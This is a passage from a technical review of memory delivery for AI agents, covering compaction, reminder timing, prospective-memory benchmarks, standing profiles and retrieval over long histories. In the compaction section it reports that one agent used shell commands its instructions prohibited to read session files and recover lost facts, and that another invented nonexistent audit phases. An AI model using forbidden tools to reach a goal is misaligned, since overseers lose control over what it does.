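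The program delivered the notes, but they did not make the code more correct. All 12 runs that Saha graded passed the tests, including three with no memory system. The agents could apparently find what they needed in the code, as agents often could in the tests of context files. The agent that never opened its notes may therefore have lost little, and its behaviour is weak evidence about tasks where the notes contain information missing from the code. This was also a single run, although it fits Vercel's finding that agents often left a documentation skill unopened.

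The savings are just as uncertain. In the table, the first hook run took longer than the run without delivery, and the proxy run was slower and more expensive, although Saha describes the direction as consistent across every metric and both delivery channels. Saha makes no claim about speed and estimates that a defensible percentage would need 15 to 20 runs for each condition. Saha wrote both the tool and the test, and published the transcripts and logs so that others can check them.

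### What summaries leave out

Compaction is the clearest reason to have the harness keep notes. In Saha's second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, audited 64 source files in one long session, and the harness compacted the conversation whenever it neared 100,000 tokens. The agent began by reading ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, from a file that Saha then deleted. It had to include those facts in its final report. Saha ran the test once with the facts only in the conversation, and once with the harness also storing them as one-line notes and injecting them after each compaction.

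Without stored notes, 106 of the run's 108 summaries, including the first, omitted all ten facts. The two exceptions came after one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into the conversation, and the facts were lost again one compaction later. With stored notes, the agent received all ten at each of the 138 resumptions, which took about 240 tokens each time. In that run, the first three summaries and the last 72 also omitted the facts, even though the facts were in the text being summarised.

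The harness delivered the notes every time, which is unsurprising because it copies them from disk and the summary can't affect them. The losses from the summaries are more informative, although they come from one small model and involve facts unrelated to the audit. All 12 Camel runs went through at least one compaction and still finished the job. Summaries apparently keep enough of what the current task needs but are much less reliable for anything else.

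The agent without notes still got all ten facts into its final report. It searched Claude Code's session files on disk, using shell commands that its instructions prohibited, and copied the facts from there, so Saha discounts the score. It is still a good example of model-requested retrieval working when the model knows that something is missing. The agent went looking for the facts because the final prompt asked for them, and nothing in the middle of the audit would have prompted the same search.

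The run with injected notes also had problems. Saha had stored the ten facts but not the audit plan, and the agent lost track of the plan. It skipped two phases and invented others, at one point describing a "Phase 52" in an audit with 16. Each summary then repeated the invented plan. This run found 70% of the declarations it was supposed to list, against 93% for the run without notes, and cost 36% more. The comparison is not fair, because the agent with notes could read less of a file at a time. Claude Code has a safeguard that stops a session when its context refills too quickly after compaction, and the extra text from the memory system triggered it sooner. The result still shows that injection protects only information that someone has stored.

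Lost context also costs money in ordinary work. Across nine of the Camel runs, agents re-read material 61 times. In 24 of those cases, they had first read it before a compaction. Three of the runs accounted for almost all of this.

### Text in the context that the model does not act on

Even if a note is in the context from the start, the model must still connect it to the right moment, perhaps hours later. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, which means remembering to do something in the future rather than recalling a fact when asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests it with 1,265 tasks. In a typical task, a user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi. After many unrelated messages, the user says, "I've arrived," and a good assistant reminds them about the cello.

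For comparison, the researchers used the same conversations but asked directly where the cello was. GPT-4o answered such questions correctly at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from above 90% in the shortest conversations to below 40% in the longest. The information was in the context throughout, so delivering it better at the start of the conversation would not have helped.

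GPT-4o gave a reminder in 63% of ordinary cases but only 22% when the user's last message also contained another request. When the user had added an explicit instruction like "give me a heads-up if I forget", GPT-4.1's success on tasks about where things were or what state they were in rose from 57% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it rose from 32% to 81%. A working note will therefore probably help more if it specifies what to do and when than if it only records a fact.

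More reasoning also helped, but it came with more unnecessary reminders. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the needed reminder in 98% of the shorter conversations and 93% of those with 40,000 tokens. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it gave an unnecessary reminder 56% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 17% of the time, partly because it gave fewer reminders of any kind.

Zhang and colleagues also tested memory systems that use similarity retrieval, with GPT-4.1 writing the answers. Simple embedding search scored 51.6% overall, compared with 60.0% when GPT-4.1 had the full conversation. In three of the five task types, more than 94% of the pairs of constraint and later message shared no content words, so a search based on the later message had little to match. The only memory system to beat the full conversation, at 62.3%, kept important facts permanently in the system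 prompt. Saha's path and event conditions avoid the problem because they do not depend on wording. They suit coding, where the relevant moment often corresponds to a file or a command, but a message like "I've arrived" corresponds to neither.

### Reminders on a schedule

If models miss the moment, a harness could prompt them at regular intervals. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tried this in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chose an everyday activity and decided whether any of its postponed tasks was due. Some tasks depended on the time or on an incoming message, which the agent could see only by checking a clock or an inbox. The score combines missed tasks with actions taken at the wrong time:

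$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of due tasks the agent carried out, *FP* the number of actions it took when they were not due, and *FN* the number of due tasks it missed. The table gives the average score of eight models and their total number of mistimed actions.

| Help for the agent | Average score | Mistimed actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
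| A to-do list that the agent keeps | 62.8% | 134 |
| Reminders that the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic reminders every 60 simulated minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

Agents given automatic reminders did worse than agents given no help, mainly because the reminders more than doubled the number of mistimed actions. The reminders did help on tasks that required the agent to check something. The 30-minute version had the highest success rate of any single-agent setup on tasks hidden in sources other than the clock, but that rate was only 15.8%.

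The reminders in this test only suggested that the agent check its sources and did not contain the task that was due, so the result is stronger evidence against prompting on a timer than against delivering a note at the right moment. The best setup also varied by model. GPT-5.4 did best with optional reminders, at 79.1%, while GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no help, at 78.9%. The abstract understates GPT-5.4's result by giving the 65.1% average as that model's own score.

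### A second model that decides when to speak

A fixed condition cannot anticipate every situation, and the working agent is often working on something else. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a separate model, called a "memory agent", to decide when to remind the working agent of something. At fixed intervals, the memory agent reads the working agent's recent steps and updates a small bank of notes. It then either writes a short reminder for the next call or adds nothing. The reminder might be about a requirement that the working agent is about to violate or a command that has already failed.

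With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the gains were about 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. Selective reminders worked better than injecting a reminder every time, showing the agent the whole memory bank, or using ordinary retrieval. Some of Sonnet's gain could come from having a stronger model monitor its work.

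Wu and colleagues' method can work without a stronger supervisor. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, ran it with the same model in both roles. On PM-Bench, it raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 73%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 46% to 65% and GPT-4o's from 48% to 69%, and it reduced the number of mistimed actions.

The same study contains the strongest evidence against adding memory by default. On ProactiveBench, agents watch a stream of a person's coding and writing activity and decide whether to offer help. A trained model judges whether each offer, or each decision to stay silent, was appropriate. Haiku 4.5 scored 51% with no memory. All six existing memory methods lowered its score, to between 28% and 38%. Wu and colleagues' method reduced it the least.

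Haiku 4.5's score dropped with memory because the model made fewer useful offers, not because it made many unwanted ones. The share of opportunities it missed rose from 52% to more than 70%. The same methods raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 17% to between 57% and 66%, and all of them helped GPT-4o. ProactiveBench covers only 233 events, so the drop may reflect Haiku 4.5's behavior on this test more than the effect of retrieved memory in general. Still, a harness developer can't assume that a method that helps one model will help another, even one from the same company.

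Bei and colleagues argue that a memory can be relevant before the task it describes is due. In one of their examples, an agent must call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems retrieved the plan whenever something related came up and proposed calling too early. After the user cancelled the call, one proposed it again. Bei and colleagues' system keeps a list of unfinished intentions, each with its conditions and supporting evidence, and removes an intention once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. It scored highest on both benchmarks with all three models, although with the Claude models it also learned from the evaluator's feedback on earlier parts of the same test. *MemoProAgent* (2026) similarly reports that an assistant's performance collapsed when it received the right memory at the wrong moment or a poor memory at the right one.

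### At the start, at every turn or after an error

When a set of notes is small, the harness may not need to choose when to deliver it. In *Daedalus*, Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) had an agent practise on tasks it invented. They kept a lesson only if, after a failure, the agent succeeded three times in a row with that lesson in its context. This left 65 lessons, totalling about 3,100 tokens. They then tested ways of giving these lessons to GPT-5.4-mini on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, running each version five times.

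| How the lessons reached the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 44.3% |
| Five closest matches at each turn, then removed | 48.5% |
| Whole set at each turn, then removed | 51.5% |
| Five closest matches at each turn, kept without repeats | 54.3% |
| Whole set once, at the start | 60.2% |

Putting all the lessons in the system prompt at the start worked best and cost no more than using no lessons, because the agent needed fewer turns. Keeping the lessons in the context mattered more than choosing them well. With five lessons picked at random at each turn and then kept, the agent scored 51.7%, not significantly different from 54.3% with embedding search. Having the model write a search query for each turn gave 44.2%, the same as no lessons, and cost more than three times as much as searching with the agent's own reasoning.

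These tests compared standing context with similarity retrieval, so they don't show how Saha's conditions would perform. Saha's harness leaves a delivered note in the conversation until the next compaction, which makes it closer to the versions that kept the lessons. Wu and colleagues' reminders disappear after one call but still helped, probably because a model wrote each one for the decision at hand, while the AppWorld lessons were general advice that stayed useful throughout a task. A larger set of notes would be harder to fit at the start, so the system would again have to choose which ones to include.

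Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Agent Memory Distillation*, tested giving small models notes made from the successful work of a larger one, GPT-5-mini. At the start of a task, the harness injected a general plan and worked examples retrieved by similarity. When a tool call failed, it looked up the function by name and added a correct example of its use to the error message.

Most of the improvement came from the notes given at the start. On AppWorld, they raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 15% to 47%, and adding the error trigger brought it to 49%. Among the other three models, the error trigger added 0.6 points for two and subtracted 3 points for the third. The trigger helped more when the agent had only the general plan and no worked examples, raising the success rate of Gemma4-E4B from 30% to 40%.

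An example of the correct call helps less after the error if the agent has already seen one. The worked examples may also have been unusually helpful because, as Kim and colleagues describe the method, the larger model attempts the same tasks that the small models face later. An agent starting on unfamiliar work would have fewer close examples and might benefit more from help after an error.

### Ordering the model to check first

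Anthropic's memory tool falls between hooks and free choice because it has a built-in instruction for the model to view the memory directory first. Under the same instruction, the model should record its progress as it works and assume that its context could be reset at any moment. Anthropic recommends using the tool with compaction, so that anything that must survive a summary is also in a file.

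For projects that take several sessions, Anthropic suggests that the first session create a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any startup script. Each later session reads these first and updates the log before it ends. The agent should mark a feature complete only after testing that it works end to end, because the next session will rely on the log. This would have helped in Saha's audit, where the plan existed only in the conversation and the agent worked from an invented one.

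With this design, the developer chooses when the first check happens and the model chooses which files to open. It works well for a progress log, which every session needs. It works less well for the warning about the catch-all route, because the model would have to open the right file at the start, before it knows that it will edit the routes, and then remember the warning when it edits them. *TriggerBench* suggests that remembering the warning is the harder step in a long session.

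An instruction to look up notes does not guarantee that the model will do so. In Vercel's test, a single line in AGENTS.md nearly always worked. In Saha's, the instruction files mentioned the memory tools 32 times, but the agent with four relevant notes never used them. Wording and position may explain the difference, since Anthropic's instruction is a direct order in capital letters in the system prompt. Saha did not compare the hooks with an order that strong, so the experiment shows that automatic delivery beats optional lookup but leaves compulsory lookup untested.

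## Personal facts that no search query resembles

Saha's harness could deliver a working note on time because an observable event, such as the agent opening a particular file, marked the right moment. Such an event rarely marks the moment when a fact about a person becomes relevant. Suppose a user mentions that she keeps lilies in the living room and, weeks later, asks for advice on adopting a cat. Lilies are highly toxic to cats, so a good answer would tell her to remove them first. A designer is unlikely to have written a trigger for that combination, so the remaining options are standing context, similarity retrieval and searches that the model requests. Li and colleagues tested all three on InMind, the benchmark they built from pairs like the tree-nut allergy and the macaron recipe.

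### Where the retrieval hypothesis fails

Similarity retrieval depends on the retrieval hypothesis, that a cheap score computed from the request alone will find any memory *m* the answer needs. In symbols, with *M*, *q* and *θ* as before:

$$m \text{ is necessary for } q \;\Rightarrow\; m \in \text{Retrieve}(M; q, \theta) \text{ for some } \theta$$

Li and colleagues call the pairs that break the hypothesis implicit associations. In these pairs, the answer needs the memory, but the two texts are far apart in wording and topic, and background knowledge connects them. In the lily example, that knowledge comes from veterinary medicine. Other InMind pairs depend on knowledge of religion or law. A user who follows halal rules asks about a medicine that comes in capsules, which can contain animal gelatin. A user with a pending application for US permanent residence asks about spending a few days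 in Canada, and leaving the US without a travel permit can put the application at risk.

A keyword search finds no match between a question about houseplants and a stored fact about a pet adoption. An embedding places the two far apart because ordinary writing treats them as separate topics. A graph of linked memories helps only if it already contains the link between lilies and cats. In a note posted with the paper, Li and colleagues compare this kind of memory to a notebook, which is useful only to someone who already suspects the answer is in it.

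### Three causes of a wrong answer

An assistant might recommend almond flour to someone with a nut allergy because the system never stored the allergy, because the model does not know what macarons contain, or because the search did not deliver the note. InMind checks for each cause. To test whether the fact was stored, every task includes a direct question about it ("what am I allergic to?") as well as the indirect one. To test the model's knowledge, GPT-5-mini also answers the indirect question with the fact placed in its context. To test the search, a separate judge checks whether the fact was in the text the model received, without seeing the answer.

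Language models wrote the first 1,000 candidate tasks from passages in public sources, such as food-allergy guidance, workplace-safety rules and product recalls. Li and colleagues discarded 700 because BM25, a word-matching formula, or MiniLM, a small embedding model, found an obvious match between the fact and the indirect question. They also removed facts that contradicted the rest of the user's history, such as a cat belonging to someone who had said she had no pets. Human experts then checked that each link was correct and changed the answer. This left 113 tasks, and the experts wrote 12 more.

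The filter used BM25 and MiniLM, which are also two of the search methods InMind tests, so their poor results are partly due to the filter. However, the filter did not use any system's answers, and a larger embedding model that wasn't part of it did only slightly better. A bigger limitation is that InMind doesn't measure how often such requests come up. The models writing the tasks were instructed to avoid shared content words, but 70% of their candidates still contained an obvious match. An ordinary search could probably find many useful personal facts.

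Li and colleagues also tested storage by inserting each fact at the end of the ninth conversation in the same 47-conversation history. The memory system then had to process the remaining 38 conversations before anyone asked about the fact.

### Results

The table gives results for the systems using the larger embedding model, text-embedding-3-large. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers. Each figure is a percentage of the 125 tasks.

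| System | How text reaches the model | Direct question | Fact in context for the indirect question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fact placed in the context | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain embedding search | Similarity retrieval | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Mem0 | Similarity retrieval | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| xMemory | Similarity retrieval | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| A-Mem | Similarity retrieval | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
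| HippoRAG 2 | Similarity retrieval over a graph | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| MemoryOS | Similarity retrieval plus a standing profile | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| A-RAG | Searches that the model requests | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| 200-line profile | Standing context | 98.4 | not reported | 68.8 |

Most of the systems answered the direct question almost every time, so they had stored the facts. The model answered 84.0% of the indirect questions when it could see the fact, so it also had the necessary knowledge. The searches, however, rarely returned the fact when the question was indirect. With 125 tasks, differences of a few points between systems are noise, but the gap between the control and the best search is far too large to be chance.

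GPT-5-mini was also the judge, and a model may favour its own answers. That bias would apply to the control as well as to the memory systems, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. A human expert checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on indirect questions and agreed with 85. In the other 15, the judge had been too generous, usually because it credited a system with using a memory that the system had never retrieved. For example, it gave A-RAG credit for a macaron recipe that advised caution "if anyone has allergies", although A-RAG's context did not mention an allergy.

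Such lucky warnings matter because Li and colleagues did not report a run with no memory. They did re-score the saved answers on whether they contained the right warning, whatever its source. The search-based systems then scored between 18.4% and 29.6%, and the control scored 85.6%. Plain search with MiniLM scored 21.6% even though it delivered the needed fact in only 0.8% of tasks, so a model without memory would probably get about a fifth of the tasks right. The control still leads the best search-based system by 56 points, which is a smaller gap than the headline figures suggest but still very large.

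### Stronger embeddings and repeated searches

Switching from MiniLM, which represents each text with 384 numbers, to text-embedding-3-large, which uses 3,072, helped only a little. The needed fact reached the context more often in all six memory systems, but the biggest rise was from 2.4% to 12.0%. Five of the six answered slightly more indirect questions correctly, and HippoRAG 2 answered fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that an embedding picks up a connection only if the two things often appear together in its training text. Grapefruit may end up near the drugs it interacts with, but few texts mention both immigration forms and weekend trips. They did not test this explanation directly.

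A-RAG, the test of model-requested retrieval, lets its model run keyword and embedding searches and open passages for up to fifteen rounds. It answered 4.8% of the indirect questions with MiniLM and 7.2% with the larger embedding model. Agents that search repeatedly do much better on long histories, where the questions usually mention what the agent needs to find.

A cat owner might ask an agent whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. The agent could search for "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?", but no stored note resembles that sentence. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" would work, but to write that query the model must first recall that lilies poison cats, then pick cats from everything else that lilies might harm, such as birds, toddlers and housemates with allergies. Each guess requires a search, and the model can't tell from the store which guess is worth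 making. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini, which did all the searching, might guess better but would still have to guess.

### A profile that is always in the context

The 200-line profile is a single text file that GPT-5-mini rewrites after each conversation. The harness puts the whole file in the system prompt when the user asks a question. The rewriting prompt tells GPT-5-mini to keep a fact only if it would change the assistant's advice or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user. The profile raised the score on indirect questions to 68.8% without any search, because the answering model could compare the request with every fact in the file.

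The profile still scored 15 points below the control. Missing facts explain little of the gap, since the model answered 98.4% of the direct questions using the profile, which must therefore have contained nearly every fact. The more likely cause is the difficulty of noticing one relevant line among many unrelated ones. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues likewise found models that could state a fact when asked but did not act on it unprompted.

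A second benchmark supports both points. *Towards Root Memory* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from a different team at the same university, contains 2,216 multiple-choice questions about 20 simulated users with about 15,000 memories in total. Each question requires a memory that does not resemble it, and the user's memories also include a decoy that does. For instance, a user who likes fish tanks also has a cat, which could harm the fish in an open-top tank. Guessing would score 25%. The best search method, which gave GPT-5.1 the 30 closest memories, scored 43.4%. With all of the user's memories in context, GPT-5.1 scored 70.4% and Qwen3-Max 75.5%.

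MiniLM search returned the decoy for 82.7% of questions and the needed memory for only 26.9%. Answers were correct 75.4% of the time when it returned the needed memory without the decoy, and 60.9% of the time when it returned both. Even when all the memories were visible, about a fifth of the answers followed the decoy. Ding and colleagues designed the questions to mislead a similarity search, so these figures, like InMind's, describe hard cases rather than typical ones.

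Li and colleagues present the profile as a diagnostic and do not recommend it as a product. One reason is that InMind has no tasks in which the right response is to leave a fact unmentioned, so an assistant that added a caution about every line of the profile to every answer would score well but be very irritating to use. Visible but irrelevant facts have also distorted ordinary answers in other experiments.

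The file is also limited to 200 lines and 25,000 bytes. The facts kept from 47 conversations fit, but those from several years of conversation would not, and new facts would start to push out old ones. The rewriting prompt suits InMind unusually well, because it asks for facts that affect advice or prevent harm, and most of InMind's tasks concern health and safety. A profile written to record tastes and hobbies might do worse.

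The last objection to a standing profile is privacy. InMind's facts include domestic violence, medical conditions and immigration status. A standing profile sends every stored fact with every request, even one for a pasta recipe, whereas a search exposes only the few notes it returns.

### Deciding what stays visible

A profile cannot contain everything, so a system needs a rule for choosing which facts to keep in it permanently. Li and colleagues call this routing. It can fail even in a system like MemoryOS, which in principle combines the strengths of both designs by putting a user profile in every context and adding memories found by similarity. MemoryOS could recall 96.8% of the facts when asked, but its context, including the profile, contained the needed fact for only 7.2% of the indirect questions.

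MemoryOS promotes a memory when a score called heat passes a threshold. Other systems go by how recent a memory is or how often it comes up. All of these measure how important a fact has seemed so far, so they can miss an allergy that a person mentions only once. The rewriting prompt for the 200-line profile instead has the model consider what would happen if the assistant forgot the fact, which probably explains much of its advantage. The right test also depends on the job, because the harm from forgetting a given fact differs between a medical assistant and a coding agent.

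Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, found the same weakness in a different kind of memory. A model running on a phone or laptop can store the internal values it computed for earlier text (its KV cache) to avoid processing that text again. When the cache grows too large, a rule discards part of it. They tested several such rules on 100 conversations in which a user mentions a drug allergy or a similar fact in passing. When a fifth of the cache was kept, the fact survived until the final question 0–1% of the time, compared with 97% for the full cache. Two of the rules had seemed to work, at 83% and 87%, but only when they were applied with the final question already available.

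*Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that even selecting memories for their usefulness tends to drop constraints, the kind of fact InMind tests. Its system therefore uses importance to rank memories but never to delete them.

### Preparing for questions in advance

A system can also try to predict when each fact will matter, instead of keeping every fact visible. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang et al., 2026) has a language model save each memory with descriptions of likely future situations, so a note about an allergy might be saved with "choosing a restaurant for a team dinner". A later request can then match the situation even if it does not match the note. On LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark whose requests share little wording with the memories they depend on, T-Mem scored 74.8% and the next best system scored 48.6%. Without its descriptions of scenes and future situations,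 T-Mem scored 52.6%.

Those gains came from descriptions attached to whole stretches of conversation. Guo and colleagues could not measure the version for single facts, such as an allergy, because no benchmark available to them tested it. T-Mem also did much worse on Ding and colleagues' questions, scoring 44.2%, less than a point above the next best memory system. The method works only for situations the model thought of when it saved the note, and the model may list restaurants but not macarons.

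Ding and colleagues' own system, RootMem, combines related memories into rules. It turns one note that a user works in a studio and another that her cat stays there into a rule to consider the cat whenever a question concerns the studio. For each request, a language model reads the conditions of all the rules and picks those that apply. RootMem scored 55.2%, 12 points above the best search method but 15 below GPT-5.1 with all the memories in its context.

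MemDream, the system in *Remember Before You're Asked* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), prepares its memory between conversations. It invents questions that need two separate notes, checks whether a search finds both, and repairs the memory if it does not. In the paper's example, one note records a nut allergy and the other a liking for baking. MemDream improved on earlier systems in two general memory benchmarks, but Lu and colleagues did not test it on InMind. It may struggle there because it chooses which notes to pair by how often an ordinary search returns them together, so it would not pair the allergy with baking if searches never returned both.

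### Scoring every memory

Running a full language model over every stored memory would find the lilies but take too much compute. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three of InMind's four authors, tries a version that takes less. It uses Jev, a model adapted from a language model to output a probability instead of text. Jev estimates how likely each stored exchange is to contain personal information that the answer needs, including indirectly relevant information. The harness then adds the five exchanges with the highest scores to the context. Jetriever is therefore automatic injection, but it selects exchanges by a model's judgement of their usefulness instead of by similarity.

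On InMind, Jetriever ranked the needed exchange first out of 241 in 84.8% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for the better of BM25 and MiniLM. When one user with high blood pressure asked about cold medicine, Jetriever ranked the diagnosis first, MiniLM ranked it 54th and BM25 ranked it 178th. GPT-5-mini then answered 76.0% of the indirect questions correctly. That is nine more tasks than with the 200-line profile, which is too small a difference to show that Jetriever is better. The results do show that a system can find a memory without including it in every context.

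A smaller comparison on 20 tasks suggests that the scoring model's world knowledge and its ability to distinguish the needed exchange from loosely relevant ones both matter. Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, placed the needed exchange among the top 50 in only 6 tasks, probably because it has too little world knowledge. Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, did so in 18 tasks but ranked it first in only 8, because it also gave high scores to many loosely relevant exchanges. Jev ranked it first in 17.

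Jetriever shares some of InMind's limitations. It always passes five exchanges to the answering model, and the benchmark still does not penalise needless warnings. The question put to Jev mentions indirect relevance, which is what InMind tests. On privacy, the answering model receives only those five exchanges, but the scoring model processes the whole history on every request.

The cost grows in proportion to the history. Scoring 241 exchanges cost $0.0083 per request. At the same price per exchange, scoring 100,000 would cost about $3.50 per request and, at the speed measured in a separate batch test, take more than 20 minutes. The usual remedy is to narrow the list first with a cheap similarity search, but that search would drop the exchange about the lilies before Jev could score it.

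## Searching long histories

Questions about a long record of past work usually make it clear that the model needs to look something up. The requests about lilies and macarons were hard because they gave no such sign. If a user asks which customer reported the bug behind the March rollback, the model can tell that the answer is missing from its context, and it can take search terms from the question. Long histories are the strongest case for model-requested retrieval, because the model can read the results of one search and then search again.

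### A question that needs two records

Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's software and keeps a log with thousands of entries. One entry from March reads "Rolled back release 4.12 because of ticket 8841." An earlier one reads "Ticket 8841: Harlow Dental receives two invoices for every order." The user asks, "Which customer reported the bug that made us roll back the March release?"

A fixed pipeline with similarity retrieval searches once, using the user's question as the query. If it adds the five closest entries to the context, the rollback entry will probably be among them. The ticket entry may not be, because it mentions neither a rollback nor a release and competes with every other customer complaint in the log. If it is left out, the context will contain the ticket number, but the model will have no way to look it up.

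An agent with a search tool can go further:

1. The model searches for "rolled back" and finds the entry that names ticket 8841.
2. It reads the entry and sees that the customer's name is missing.
3. It searches for "8841", a number that does not appear in the question.
4. It finds Harlow Dental and stops.

*APDMem* (2026) gives a similar example from personal conversations. To answer "How old was I when Alex was born?", the agent finds in one session that Alex is 21 and in another that the user has just turned 32, and subtracts. With GPT-4.1, an agent that controlled the search answered 87.8% of questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for fixed retrieval from the same store.

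### Answers that stayed in storage

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, compared a search agent called DCI-Lite with eight memory systems, one of which puts the whole history in the context. The agent comes from *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), which argues that a single top-*k* retrieval step gives a model too narrow a view of a collection. DCI-Lite keeps the history as plain text, without an index. The model searches the text with grep, a command that finds lines matching a pattern, and opens the parts it selects.

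The tests fall into five families: questions about personal conversations, questions over a large collection of passages, questions about logs of earlier agent work, memory stress tests, and interactive tasks such as simulated housework and shopping. Nearly all the work used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three families and each system's average rank over all tests (lower is better).

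| System | Personal chats (LoCoMo) | Passages (HotpotQA) | Agent logs (average of three sets) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 61.5 | 58.0 | 35.4 | 4.00 |
| HippoRAG (graph of facts) | 58.0 | 83.5 | 20.8 | 4.17 |
| PlugMem (three linked stores) | 53.0 | 63.5 | 19.9 | 6.94 |
| Mem-T (trained memory policy) | 66.5 | 63.5 | 22.7 | 6.06 |
| DCI-Lite (model searches raw text) | 45.0 | 87.5 | 31.6 | 3.67 |

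DCI-Lite generalised best, but by a narrow margin. It did worse than every other system on personal chats, and worse than using the whole history on two of the three sets of agent logs. Its advantage over the systems with prepared memories is clearer on the logs. To investigate why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check, for 60 questions, whether the answer could still be recovered from what each system had stored. It could be recovered for 10% of questions with HippoRAG, 35% with SimpleMem, 83% with AMA-Agent and 98% with PlugMem.

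HippoRAG lost the answers while building its memory, because it extracts facts about people and things and drops step numbers and actions. No search of that memory can find the step at which an agent left a product page. PlugMem kept almost everything but answered only about a fifth of the questions. Its harness picks one store by similarity and returns a compact note, and the model cannot ask for the rest. Better retrieval would not fix all of these failures, since Qwen3-32B answered only 35% of the questions with the history in its context.

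The agent's lead also depended on the wording of the question. On HotpotQA, DCI-Lite beat HippoRAG by 11.3 points when the question named neither of its two key entities directly, but lost by 3.1 points when the question named both.

On LoCoMo, where 60.7% of questions required combining several records, the systems with an index beat DCI-Lite by 13 to 14 points, which fits poorly with the shop example. A likely reason is that Qwen3-32B writes poor follow-up queries. In *MemoryTax*, Peng (2026) gave a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, one LoCoMo conversation as a plain file, and it answered between 97% and 99% of 152 questions in three different coding agents. That is a single conversation, but the gap is too wide for the choice of questions alone to explain.

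In the interactive tasks, no memory system consistently beat the plain history, but a sheet of rules did. Chen and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, based on expert runs, and put them in the system prompt, which raised a small model's success rate at simulated housework from 46.7% to 71.7%. Keeping the rules in context at all times suited this job because the same few procedures applied every time.

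### AutoMEM

Chen and colleagues' own system, AutoMEM, adds an index to the search agent. At each step, the model chooses whether to search the raw text, read a particular record, query the index, or send a short history whole to the answering model. A second call to the same model judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, that call also identifies what is missing, and the loop runs again. In a cheaper version, the model plans once, the harness runs the searches in parallel, and nothing checks the result.

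| System | LoCoMo accuracy | Tokens per question: LoCoMo | HotpotQA | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 61.5% | 19,800 | 900 | 32,800 |
| DCI-Lite | 45.0% | 10,800 | 1,300 | 8,800 |
| AutoMEM, one pass | 63.5% | 6,900 | 2,000 | 8,200 |
| AutoMEM, full loop | 67.3% | 24,800 | 5,900 | 25,300 |

With AutoMEM included in the comparison, its average rank was 3.10 and DCI-Lite's was 4.10. The token counts exclude building the index, which adds between 600 and 20,800 tokens per question when spread over the questions asked. AutoMEM leads Mem-T on LoCoMo by less than two questions out of 200. Some of its gain over DCI-Lite may come from being able to send the whole history, since LoCoMo conversations are short enough to fit.

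Chen and colleagues measured how long each memory took to prepare but not how long each answer took. HippoRAG took 12,564 seconds, about three and a half hours, to process 2,000 passages, while DCI-Lite needed no preparation. AutoMEM's full loop makes three or four sequential model calls per question, and more if the judge triggers them.

### Recovering what a summary dropped

A searchable record also helps with the losses from compaction that Saha measured. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026), the harness summarises the context when it fills up, as usual, but also appends every message and tool result to a plain-text log. After the first compaction, the model gets a tool for searching that log. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately with this design and with several others.

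In ContextBench, the model reads up to 968,000 tokens of records before it is asked for exact values. The searchable log scored 97.4% on one task and 95.3% on the other, while agents that relied on summaries or hid old tool results scored between 6.6% and 20.7%. The log helped little with questions about causes and changes in agent records, because summaries tend to keep that information. It gained 0.9 points over summaries alone and used 2.3 times as many tokens.

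A third result comes from sets of three research questions, where the trained agent with a log beat the trained agent with summaries by 8.8 points, 46.9% to 38.1%. Most of that lead exists because training made the summarising agent worse, lowering its score from 45.2%.

### A first search by the harness

The harness can also run the first search and leave any others to the model. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on 2,496 questions about records of agents doing tasks such as browsing websites, fixing code and querying databases. (Chen and colleagues' agent logs come from the same benchmark.) Their system, AMA-Agent, stores each record as a graph of states and the actions that link them. For each question, the harness adds the five most similar entries to the context. If the model judges that these are not enough, it can follow links in the graph or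 run a keyword search, for which it may write its own scripts.

In a random sample of 200 questions, the model used the graph tool on 10.0%, usually for questions with several steps, and the keyword tool on 23.5%, usually to count something across the whole record. In most of the others, it judged the first retrieval sufficient. Although the model used the tools on at most about a third of the sampled questions, AMA-Agent answered 57% of all the questions correctly with them and 44% without them.

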